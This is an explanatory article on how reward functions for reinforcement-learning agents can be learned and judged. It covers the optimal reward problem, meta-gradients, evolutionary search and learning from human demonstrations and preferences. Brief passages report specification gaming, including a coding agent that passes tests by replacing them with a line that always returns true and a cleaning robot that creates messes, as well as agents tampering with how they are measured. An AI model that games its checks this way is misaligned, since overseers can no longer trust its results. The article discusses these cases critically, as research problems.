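# What should judge a learned reward function? Human imitation, information seeking and homeostasis as meta-objectives

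## What a reward function is, and what could judge one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change and it receives a number, the reward. It has to discover which actions bring the most reward over time. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. An engineer usually writes it by hand, but a computer can also search for one by trying many reward functions and keeping those that score well on some measure, called the meta-objective. Researchers have proposed very different meta-objectives, including resembling human behaviour, gaining knowledge and keeping a body stable.

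### A grid with food and water

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built a toy world with all the parts. It is a six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations change between runs but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating keeps hunger away for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst has a one in ten chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat, so it cannot just stay beside the food.

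The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, such as drinking when it is thirsty and at the water. The reward function in this world depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so it has one number for each of the four combinations. Because the reward at a single step is a poor guide to later rewards, the agent also learns a value function, which estimates the reward still ahead. The value of a situation is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount (0.99 here) that gives later rewards less weight. A thirsty agent one square from the water has a poor reward but a decent value, because it can soon drink.

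The value function and the reward function hold different kinds of knowledge. The location of water changes from lifetime to lifetime, so the agent must learn it afresh each time, and the value function stores what it learns. Thirst gets in the way of eating in every version of the world, so a reward function can carry that knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

Singh and colleagues measured an agent's fitness by counting the steps on which it was not hungry, regardless of thirst. The obvious reward function rewards only not being hungry, but it did very poorly. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best gave 1.0 for fed but thirsty, 0.5 for fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for hungry and thirsty. The difference of 0.04 between the last two values is a small penalty for thirst when the agent is hungry, and its size matters a good deal. Some reward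 functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but their agents had low fitness.

So the experiment contains two measures. The agent learns from the reward function. The fitness count never reaches the agent; it picks the reward function, which makes it the meta-objective. Training an agent on one reward function is the inner loop, and changing the reward function to raise the meta-objective is the outer loop. (Later work calls the whole search the optimal reward problem.)

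### Why not write the reward by hand

When people write reward functions, a well-known problem is specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the written objective in a way its author did not want. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, gives the example of a boat in the video game Coast Runners that ran up a high score this way. He also describes a coding agent that earns points when its program passes a set of tests, and can collect them by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true". *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) describes a cleaning robot whose score goes up with every mess it cleans, and which may discover that it does best by making messes. Patching one exploit may only open the way to another.

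A fixed reward also transfers poorly when the environment changes. In course slides, Knox gives the example of a grid with a goal square, where each action towards the goal earns a reward of 0 and any other action earns −1. The designer has written down which actions lead to the goal, so if someone moves the goal, the reward function still favours actions that lead to the old square.

A reward can state the goal correctly and still guide learning poorly, as the food-and-water grid shows. Researchers therefore distinguish extrinsic reward, which defines the task, from intrinsic reward, which the agent generates to guide its own learning. Curiosity bonuses are the standard intrinsic reward, but designers mostly write those by hand too. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argues that such general-purpose rewards often fit the task poorly and ignore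 how the particular agent learns.

Learning the reward function is a reasonable answer to slow teaching and to changed surroundings. It is a much weaker answer to gaming, because the outer loop also optimises, and a careless meta-objective can be gamed too.

### What judges the judge

If a reward function needs a judge, that judge seems to need one too, and so on. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) traces this chain for living things: rewards depend on homeostatic set points (the target values of regulated quantities such as body temperature), set points come from evolution, and evolution depends on thermodynamic conditions that make it possible. An engineer cannot go back that far and has to stop somewhere.

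The regress usually ends at one of five standards for judging a reward function. One is a task score, where the designer simply declares the goal, such as winning the match or opening the door. Under reproductive fitness, the reward functions that remain are those of agents that survive and breed. Under human approval, people rate behaviour or demonstrate what they want. Knowledge is measured by how much an agent trained on the reward function finds out about its world. Stability is measured by how well such an agent keeps chosen quantities, in its body or its surroundings, near their targets.

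It is hard to remove the human designer at any of these levels. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) calls for machines that learn as autonomously as animals do, and proposes an outer loop that shapes nearly everything about the learner. Humans would design only the training environments and the fitness function at the top, which the paper calls "externally handcrafted". The regress therefore ends with a person's choice of fitness function.

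Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, come closer to a judge that nobody designed. Their simulated prey and predators inherit four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Offspring get the parent's weights with some random mutation and must learn their behaviour from scratch. Nobody scores the weights. Animals that run out of energy die, and those with plenty are more likely to reproduce. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which looks like fear. But in two of the five runs under default settings, they evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong one for seeing other prey. In those runs, grouping seems to have partly replaced fleeing as a defence. The same judge can evidently select opposite reward functions. Kanagawa and Doya also still had some influence over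 the judging, since they chose how an animal's energy affects its chances of reproducing and dying.

A judge could also be part of the agent. In Gershman's *Subjective functions* (2025), the agent picks its own goals, and each goal defines a reward function that gives 1 when the agent reaches it and 0 otherwise. The agent picks goals by their expected prediction error, U = V − V̂, where V is the reward it would actually collect while pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward, held fixed during the calculation. Once the agent has mastered a goal, the two are equal, U is zero, and the agent moves on to another. Gershman argues that the agent would not benefit from declaring everything rewarding, because it would also come to expect that reward and U would fall to zero again.

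This is a true meta-objective, but it only partly resembles knowledge-seeking, because U measures pleasant surprise about reward. When the agent's estimate of reward is too high, U is negative, and the agent will tend to avoid information that would correct the estimate. Gershman counts this in the theory's favour, since people do the same (those at risk of Huntington disease often avoid the genetic test). That may be right as a description of people, but avoiding information is a less desirable property in a judge meant to represent knowledge-seeking.

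### Slow judges and fast learners

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest reason for not having an agent learn directly from the meta-objective, which is that the measures most worth trusting are very hard to learn from. If a business's only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, its managers make millions of decisions over many years and then receive one bit of information, with no hint of which decision caused the bankruptcy. Death and reproductive success give similarly little feedback. Branwen therefore describes two levels, in which a slow outer loss (a loss is a score to drive down) is tied to ground truth and is used to train and constrain a fast inner loss. The agent does most of its learning from the inner loss, even though that loss may be misguided.

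His example from AI is a team of agents that DeepMind trained to play capture-the-flag in the shooter game Quake. Within a match, each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. After each set of matches, a second process compared the 30 agents by whether they won, and replaced the weak ones, including their internal rewards, with mutated copies of the better ones. A reward scheme that lets an agent collect a lot of internal reward while its team loses therefore doesn't last.

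This is a persuasive account of why two loops beat one, but it offers less reassurance. The correction comes only after failures, and Branwen notes that a large company can take decades to die. Selection also needs faithful copying, and he argues that companies lack it, which is why they go bankrupt all the time without evolving into better ones. Software copies perfectly, so that worry does not carry over to AI. But Dupoux and colleagues point out that the outer loop would need millions of data points, each of them a whole simulated life.

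Branwen calls the outer loss "uncheatable". That fairly describes death or bankruptcy, but not a number that an engineer types in and labels "fitness", such as the cleaning robot's score.

### Reward, bonus or meta-objective

The literature uses both curiosity and homeostasis in more than one role, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one role for evidence about another. For example, a designer can use drive, a single number that measures how far all of an agent's regulated quantities are from their set points, in two ways. The reduction in drive at each step can be the agent's entire reward, or it can be a bonus added to a task reward. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) makes the same distinction when it describes intrinsic rewards as signals that complement or replace extrinsic ones.

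Drive works differently as a meta-objective. A designer would train many agents on many reward functions, measure each agent's drive over its lifetime, and select the reward function that kept drive lowest. That function could reward anything. It need not include drive, and the agent need never observe its own drive.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes agents that solve small puzzles with keys and doors. Each agent has four artificial needs, which events such as picking up an object relieve, and it learns from the task reward plus a bonus equal to the fall in a weighted drive. An outer loop searches over the weights and the other settings of the needs, selecting them by success on the puzzles. The meta-objective is therefore a task score. The homeostatic quantity is a bonus in the agent's reward, though on a quick reading it could be mistaken for the meta-objective.

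The difference affects what Metoyer's main negative result means. After the search, he added an action that sets every need to zero without penalty, and average success over training on one puzzle fell from 0.829 to 0.136. This shows the failure of a bonus that a judge had selected when the exploit was not available. The experiment does not test whether drive would do better or worse as the judge.

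Zheng and colleagues trained agents in the inner loop only on a learned intrinsic reward, and scored that reward by the task reward an agent collected over its whole lifetime. In a world with a hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged the agent to explore places it was uncertain about. This supports using information-seeking as a reward when a task score is the judge, but not as the judge itself. Most published work on curiosity and homeostasis studies them as rewards or bonuses, so anyone arguing for either as a meta-objective has to draw on that work and account for the difference.

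*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has a similar name but describes a different method. It trains a single chat model in three roles: answering questions, grading its own answers, and, as "meta-judge", choosing the better of its own gradings. These comparisons become training data for the grading. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), describes several later variants. None of these methods has a meta-objective in the sense used above, because no outer loop scores a reward function by the results of training an agent on it.

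The meta-judge was the same kind of model as the grader and had a similar bias. The grader favoured long answers and the meta-judge favoured long gradings, so the researchers had to filter for length at both levels. They also began by training the model on answers ranked by humans.

### Where the positions part

The oldest position on the meta-objective is that people should judge reward functions, through imitation or feedback. A recent proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn from their own experience still uses feedback from users. A second position is to score reward functions by the knowledge they lead to, and a third is to score them by the stability of the agent's body or environment.

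The fourth is Byrnes's, and it criticizes the others. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning, but strongly disagrees that they know how to make it care about human welfare. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* asks which reward function would do that, and says there may be none.

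The disagreement is partly about whether an agent that seeks surprise, or one that avoids it, ends up doing anything people want done. It is also partly about tampering, since an agent that can interfere with how it is measured may find that easier than doing the task. Defenders of homeostasis also claim that giving an agent a target it can fully reach limits the harm it will do in pursuing it, which their critics doubt. Much of the appeal of knowledge and stability as objectives comes from the wish to do without human data, but it is unclear how much of that data an agent needs before it can learn anything from either measure.

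## How a reward function is learned from a meta-objective

Singh and colleagues used a crude search in the food-and-water grid. They trained agents on each of 3,240 reward functions and kept the best. But the problem they were solving can be stated exactly, and a lot of later work on learned rewards starts from that statement.

### The optimal reward problem

Take a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could use, and a range of environments it might face. Pick one reward function r and draw an environment at random. The agent lives out one lifetime there, learning from r as it goes, and the full record of what it observed and did is its history, h. A fitness function F turns that history into a single number. The optimal reward function r* is the one with the highest expected fitness:

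r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where E is the average over environments and over chance events within a lifetime.

The meta-objective F can be any rule that maps a history to a number. The optimal reward r* is defined for one particular agent, so a different learner in the same environments may have a different optimal reward. Because F covers the agent's whole lifetime, including the early part when it performs badly, a reward function that helps the agent learn quickly can score higher than one that leads to better behaviour in the very long run.

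One of the candidate reward functions rewards the agent whenever its fitness goes up. Singh, Lewis and colleagues call this the fitness-based reward in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Because the set includes it, the best candidate must do at least as well as rewarding the agent directly for what the designer wants. Experiments are needed to measure how much better it can do.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used the six-by-six grid again, with two boxes in the corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat then or the food escapes. An open box closes again with a one in ten chance per step. Fitness is the number of meals. They tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

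In the harder version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best reward function gave 0.5 for being fed with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. It gave −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half-open and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. A hungry agent was therefore penalized slightly less for opening a box, even an empty one, than for anything else it could do, and agents spent the first half of their lifetimes running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared, they had already learned how to get to it. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn that boxes mattered only at step 10,000. They mostly waited by one box for it to close, although going back and forth between the two would usually have yielded more food.

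The box-opening would look like play to an onlooker. The search selected it only because it helped the agent later, and nobody wrote play into the reward. Some of the other reward functions encouraged too much of it, and their agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

An agent can do better when its reward differs from what the designer wants, because the agent has limits. An agent with unlimited time, a stable world and a learning method that always converges would eventually reach the fittest behaviour with a fitness-based reward. But actual agents have short lives, see only part of their surroundings and plan only a few steps ahead.

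Singh and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. After the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent sees a worm only when standing on it. It builds a model of its world from experience and plans with that model. But the model treats the current observation as a full description of the situation, so it predicts worms in places where the agent once found them.

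When rewarded only for eating, this agent ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.51. Agents with the best reward function ate 408.70. That function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on a novelty term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Most of the weight was on novelty, which the designer did not care about. The agent's model was still wrong, but the novelty term was strong enough to override its false predictions.

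Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared this agent with one that could remember which corridors it had checked. Over a longer run, the agent with the better memory ate 0.1153 worms per step, and the forgetful agent with the right reward ate 0.0745. A good reward therefore brought a badly limited agent to about two thirds of the better agent's rate.

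Sorg and colleagues also varied an agent's limits directly. In this version the worm was visible, but the agent could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it needed eight. An agent with a planning depth of zero acts at random, so no reward function helps it. With a depth of eight or more, the plain reward for eating was as good as any other. At depths in between, the tuned reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. They conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a separate reward.

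If this is right, learned rewards compensate for agents' limitations, and their value in any given environment should shrink as agents improve. They could still be useful in other environments. An "unlimited" agent is one that can work out the best possible behaviour for its environment, and an agent that can do this in a nine-square environment may be far from able to do it elsewhere.

The same reasoning explains why the older method of adding "shaping rewards" is not enough. These are extra rewards that guide the agent without changing the optimal policy. Singh and colleagues point out that adding them is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, and further learning eventually erases the difference. The worm-hunting agent needs a permanent incentive to explore because the worm keeps moving.

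### Following the gradient through a learner

Trying every candidate reward function works only when there are few of them. A neural network reward function has thousands of adjustable numbers, with too many combinations to try. Zheng and colleagues instead used gradient ascent, which repeatedly works out which small change to the reward function would raise the lifetime score and then makes that change.

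Write η for the adjustable numbers in the reward function and θ for those in the policy. A lifetime consists of many episodes. At the end of each one the agent goes back to a starting position but keeps what it has learned. The objective is

J(η) = E[G], with G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the r's are task rewards over the entire lifetime, γ is 0.99, and the average is over tasks and random starting policies.

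In the inner loop, the agent acts and the reward network gives it a number after each step. This network has a memory. It reads the history of the lifetime so far, including any task rewards the agent has received, so it can react to what has already happened. The agent then makes actions more probable if high learned rewards followed them:

new θ = θ + α · R · ∇θ log π(a|s)

Here α is the step size, R is the discounted sum of learned rewards in the rest of the episode, and the last term is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely in situation s. Task reward does not appear in this update, but R depends on η, so the new policy also depends on η.

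In the outer loop, the updated policy acts and collects task rewards. A change in η would have changed θ, which would have changed the probabilities of the actions, which would have changed the lifetime score. The chain rule of calculus multiplies these effects together:

∇J(η) = E[G · ∇θ log π(a|s) · ∇η θ]

This is the meta-gradient. Its last factor is how much a change in the reward function would have changed the policy. The middle factor is how much that policy change affects the probability of the action the agent took, and G is the task reward the agent collected from then on. The outer loop doesn't need a formula for the environment, but it has to differentiate the agent's learning rule.

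There is a practical difficulty. Each policy update starts from the result of the one before, so the last factor reaches back through every update in the lifetime, and there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues cut the chain after five. They also trained a lifetime value function, a second network with a memory that estimates how much task reward the agent will still collect before its life ends. The outer loop then replaces G with a few observed rewards plus this estimate:

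G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

where V is the estimate after n steps. This differs from the agent's own value function, which predicts learned rewards within an episode. V lets the outer loop give credit for an action whose benefits come many episodes later, and the researchers found it crucial. It does not fully undo the truncation, because the gradient still ignores how a reward affects the policy through longer chains of updates.

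Each change to the reward function used the average of the meta-gradients from 64 lifetimes, which ran in parallel, each with its own task and random starting policy. The reward function was changed 200,000 times in this way.

### A worked example with two actions

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Its policy picks action 1 with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a sigmoid function, and θ starts at 0, so the probability starts at 0.5. The reward function gives η for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The meta-objective assigns 1 to action 1 and 0 to action 2.

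The agent's expected reward is η·σ(θ). The slope of σ at θ = 0 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the slope of the expected reward is 0.25η. With an inner step size of 1, the agent's update takes θ from 0 to 0.25η.

After the update, the expected outer score is the probability of action 1, σ(0.25η). The meta-gradient is the slope of this score with respect to η. At η = 0, it is 0.25 (the slope of σ) times 0.25 (the effect of η on θ), or 0.0625. Because it is positive, the outer loop raises η. Once η reaches 1, a fresh agent's first update takes θ to 0.25 and the probability of action 1 to about 0.56.

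If we swap the outer scores, so that action 1 scores 0 and action 2 scores 1, the expected score becomes 1 − σ(0.25η). The meta-gradient is then −0.0625, and the outer loop will make η negative. The agent, its learning rule and its two actions are unchanged, so the swap alone makes the search find a penalty for action 1 instead of a reward.

For any pair of outer scores s₁ and s₂, the meta-gradient at this point is 0.0625 × (s₁ − s₂). If the judge gives both actions the same score, even a high one such as 10, the meta-gradient is zero and the reward function does not change.

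The meta-gradient also depends on the learner's current policy. If the policy already picks action 1 with probability 0.99, each factor of 0.25 becomes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the meta-gradient is more than 600 times smaller. A reward function therefore can't easily redirect a policy that has nearly settled on one action. In this example, η can also grow without limit, because a larger η always moves the agent further in its one update. Zheng and colleagues keep rewards within fixed bounds by passing the network's output through an arctangent.

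### What the learned rewards contained

They tested the method in four small grid worlds and compared it with agents that learned directly from the task reward, aiming either at the current episode or at the whole lifetime. Another baseline added a bonus for rarely visited states, and another, ICM, added a curiosity bonus based on prediction. The published learning curves average 30 runs. Agents unsurprisingly learned faster with the learned reward. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because that reward had been developed over many earlier lifetimes, while the baselines started every lifetime from nothing.

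*Empty Rooms* has four rooms and one invisible goal, which stays in place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places, as a curiosity bonus would, until they found the goal. It then encouraged them to go straight there instead. Each lifetime had only one goal, so further exploration was wasted. The two hand-written bonuses still encouraged it, which tended to hinder the agents.

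In *Random ABC*, a five-by-five room holds three objects, A, B and C, and touching one ends the episode. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, A's value is drawn at random between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. The best plan is to try A once, try C once, and then stay with the better of the two. Agents trained with the learned reward did nearly as well as a hand-coded version of that plan. In one lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the learned reward favoured A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third.

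Object B's value is also uncertain, but the learned reward discouraged agents from finding it out, because knowing it could never raise the task score. So information-seeking did emerge in these experiments, but only where information raised that score. If the meta-objective had been to gain knowledge, visiting B would have counted in an agent's favour.

In *Key-Box*, the three values are in boxes that open only after the agent picks up a key. The key has no value by itself, and everything moves between episodes, so there are more than three billion possible states. Agents that learned from the task reward did not learn to open any box in lifetimes of 5,000 episodes. The learned reward led to nearly optimal exploration because every lifetime required a key, and the reward function could store that fact.

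In the last world, *Non-stationary ABC*, A and C are worth 1 and −1, and their values swap every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise an agent's preferred behaviour a few episodes before each swap. This made the policy more random before the change, and agents recovered faster than the baselines did. The two-action example suggests that this helps because a more random policy is much easier to change.

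Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Reward networks without a memory did badly. Scoring the reward function by single episodes instead of the lifetime hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms. An agent that tries A may end that episode with a score close to −1. The reward function that led it to try A looks bad if judged on that episode alone, even though the agent benefits from the discovery for the rest of its life.

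### New actions and new learners

An outer loop that passes experience from one lifetime to the next could also pass on a policy. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two that do this. MAML learns a starting policy that adapts to a new task in a few updates, and RL² learns a policy with a memory that lasts the whole lifetime. Under familiar conditions, RL² did better than the learned reward. This makes sense because an agent with a transferred policy can already navigate the grid, while the reward method starts every agent from random behaviour. Agents trained with the learned reward eventually came close to RL² and did better than MAML.

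The learned reward function was more useful than transferred policies when the researchers changed the agent. When they swapped left with right and up with down, the transferred policies did poorly, but the reward function could still train new agents. It also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, which the transferred policies had no way to use. The researchers had learned the reward with an actor-critic, which trains a policy and a value function together, but it could also train agents using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

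The reward function can still work for an agent with a different body because it responds to changes in the agent's situation, whatever actions cause them. Zheng and colleagues describe this as knowledge of "what" to do, whereas a policy holds knowledge of "how". The optimal reward problem raises the concern that each reward function might suit only the learner it came from, and this result reduces that concern. But these tests used Random ABC, with the same room and the same kinds of object, so they don't show that a reward function can still work in a different environment.

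### Other ways to run the outer loop

Evolutionary search, unlike meta-gradients, doesn't require a learning rule that the outer loop can differentiate or enough memory to trace several updates back. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* evolves reward functions to find ones that help an agent learn better than the ordinary task reward does. Other researchers have searched for programs that compute curiosity bonuses, and Kanagawa and Doya let reward weights evolve through survival. These methods work with almost any learner, but each agent's lifetime yields only one score, whereas a meta-gradient gives a direction in which to adjust every parameter of the reward function.

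*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* treats the reward function as a reinforcement-learning agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives the inner agent, and it learns to choose rewards that help the inner agent do well on the task. The outer loop does not calculate how each reward changed the policy, so each update is simpler and takes less computation, and the method works even when the inner agent uses the rewards in a way that is not differentiable. The learning signal may be noisier, though, because the outer loop has to discover by trial and error how rewards affect the inner agent, which a meta-gradient would calculate.

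The researchers tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. They trained the reward function on 50 variations of a task and tested it on 50 others, giving each new agent only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. Agents trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on a detailed human-designed reward, even though the learned reward function received only a success-or-failure signal during testing. This is impressive for such short training, but it is based on only three random seeds. The outer loop used the detailed reward as its meta-objective, so people still had to design that reward.

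Another approach starts from the designer's reward and corrects it. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis do this within a single agent's lifetime. Their agent plans a few steps ahead, using a model that may be wrong, and prefers actions with higher planned value. After each step, the algorithm differentiates through the planning and adjusts the agent's reward to raise the reward that the designer receives. They prove that under certain conditions the adjustments converge, typically to a local optimum, where only a large change might bring further improvement.

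They also prove that a flexible enough reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model. If C(o, a) is the score the agent should give action a after observation o, its reward can be set to C(o, a) minus the discounted value, under the bad model, of the highest C at the next step. When the agent plans, it adds that quantity back and arrives at C. But this reward needs a separate entry for every observation and action, and it cancels the errors of one particular model. It is in effect a policy, and would probably lose the ability to transfer that made learned rewards attractive.

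In bi-level optimisation, one optimisation problem contains another. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) applies this to learning from human preferences. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of an agent's behaviours, a reward function is fitted to their choices, and the agent trains on it. But changing the reward changes the agent, and so changes which behaviours people will compare next. *PARL* includes this effect in the outer gradient.

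The derivation assumes that the inner loop has finished, although in practice the algorithm runs a limited number of policy updates. At the agent's best policy, the slope of its expected reward is zero, and it must still be zero at the new best policy after a small change in the reward function. Differentiating that condition shows how the best policy changes, without retracing the updates that led to it. The mathematics also assumes a single best policy and needs second derivatives. On simulated robot tasks, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples. Its outer score measures how well the reward function predicts people's choices, which is not quite the same as how much they like the resulting behaviour. In principle, a reward function could raise that score by leading the agent to behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

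### Recent work, and learning the update rule

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) considers a designer who revises the reward whenever the learner's policy changes. One of its proofs begins with a learner that picks every action equally often. The designer gives the worst action the lowest allowed reward and all the others the highest, so the learner stops picking the worst. The designer then gives the second-worst action the lowest reward as well, and so on. At each stage many mediocre actions still get the highest reward, so the reward describes the task poorly, but it teaches the learner which action to drop next. This method requires a designer who already knows which actions are bad.

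The most prominent recent success in this area, DiscoRL, learns an update rule rather than a reward function. A team at Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in 2025. An outer loop discovers the update rule, which is the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its policy and predictions, while the reward remains the game's score. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed existing rules on those games and also did well on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it.

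Several of the same researchers worked on DiscoRL and Zheng's learned rewards, and the two ideas are closely related. A learned reward affects an agent only through its updates, so learning a reward is a restricted way of learning an update rule. DiscoRL is good evidence that meta-gradients can work well beyond grid worlds, but it isn't evidence that learned rewards can, and it has no bearing on what should replace a task score as the judge. Work on learned rewards is still on a much smaller scale, as in Metoyer's 2026 puzzles with keys and doors.

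### What a meta-objective has to provide

A meta-objective must be measurable over a lifetime. In the version of the box experiment with a barren first half, a meta-objective measured only up to step 10,000 would have given all 54,000 reward functions a score of zero. The best of them ranked highest entirely because of what its agents did later. Zheng's comparison of episode and lifetime scores also supports this, since measuring only the short term penalises exploration that improves long-term results.

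The meta-objective also has to separate good reward functions from bad ones by a larger margin than chance would produce. In the corridor world, the three agents ate about 1, 60 and 409 worms, so counting worms separated them clearly. Checking only whether an agent ate at least one worm could hardly have distinguished the best agent from the one that moved at random. Scores also depend on luck because environments differ, so Singh and colleagues averaged over 200 environments to compare reward functions fairly.

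Finally, the measure has to be practical to apply over a great many lifetimes. In Empty Rooms, each change to the reward function used 64 parallel lifetimes, with five policy updates in each and eight steps per update, or 2,560 steps. Over 200,000 changes, that is about half a billion steps to produce a reward function for agents that live for at most 20,000 steps. A computer can easily check on each step whether an agent has reached the goal. A person watching one step per second without sleep would need about 16 years. People can therefore judge at this scale only through a stand-in, such as a model trained on records of what they have done or approved of.

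## Human behaviour and feedback as the judge, and the return of human data

Designers who want an AI system to serve people need to know what that means, and it is hard to see where they could learn it except from people. No instrument measures whether a headache has eased, for example, so a doctor asks the patient. This is the best argument for making human behaviour or feedback the meta-objective, and even some researchers who want AI to depend less on human data accept much of it.

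In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues against training AI on synthetic data, which programs generate to supplement human records. He says that no such data could tell him what his interviewers are thinking, which matters to him, and he offers this as a reason to learn from experience. But the experience he needs is contact with people, so his example also supports letting people judge a learned reward function.

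What people want also varies too much to be inferred from the physical world. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, point out that people in some places find food without spice bland, while people in others find spicy food painful. Even in the same video game, some players want the highest score and others want to finish as fast as possible. An agent could know everything about how the game works and still not know which its user would prefer.

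### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the ordinary problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward function. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that makes it sensible. Suppose a woman walks to work every day by a longer route that passes a bakery. A reward function that includes both arriving early and fresh bread explains her route better than one that includes only arriving early, because the detour would be foolish if she gained nothing from it.

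Ng and Russell gave an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They look for a reward function under which the observed policy π* does at least as well as every other policy π:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π*] ≥ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π]

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because every route to work is then as good as every other. Ng and Russell therefore prefer reward functions under which the observed choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Later versions allow for human error, commonly by assuming that a person in situation s takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action and β measures how reliably they pick the best action. The choice is random at β = 0 and almost perfect when β is very large.

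This is imitation as a meta-objective, and it fits the two loops quite well. The inner loop computes how an agent would behave if trained on a candidate reward function. The outer loop compares that behaviour with the person's recorded behaviour and adjusts the reward function to improve the match. If the only goal were to reproduce the person's actions in the same circumstances, supervised learning (training a policy directly on the recorded actions) would be simpler. Learning a reward function is worth the extra work when the agent has a different body or faces new circumstances, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues with swapped and diagonal moves.

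In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues identified two problems with inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that adopts the reward it infers might watch someone fetch coffee and conclude that it should have coffee itself. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, which is a poor way to teach. They proposed instead a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to watch and ask questions.

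In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), a woman can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth v to her and a staple is worth 1 − v, but the robot knows only that v is between 0 and 1. Suppose v is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But the robot would take two paperclips as a sign that she prefers them and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51. She should make two paperclips only if 92v is more than 51, so v must be above about 0.554. A robot that knows she reasons this way can tell a strong preference from a weak one, which it could not do by watching her work alone.

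The cooperative form makes better use of each human action, but it needs data in which the woman knows that the robot is watching and adjusts what she does. Old records of people going about their business don't contain such adjustments.

### Learning from comparisons and approval

People can judge many things that they can't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They trained a reward model on the answers, assuming that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

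P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps in a clip. If the model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until such predictions fit the answers, and the agent learns from the adjusted rewards. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Writing a reward function for a good backflip by hand would be hard. Developers use the same method to make language models more helpful and less harmful.

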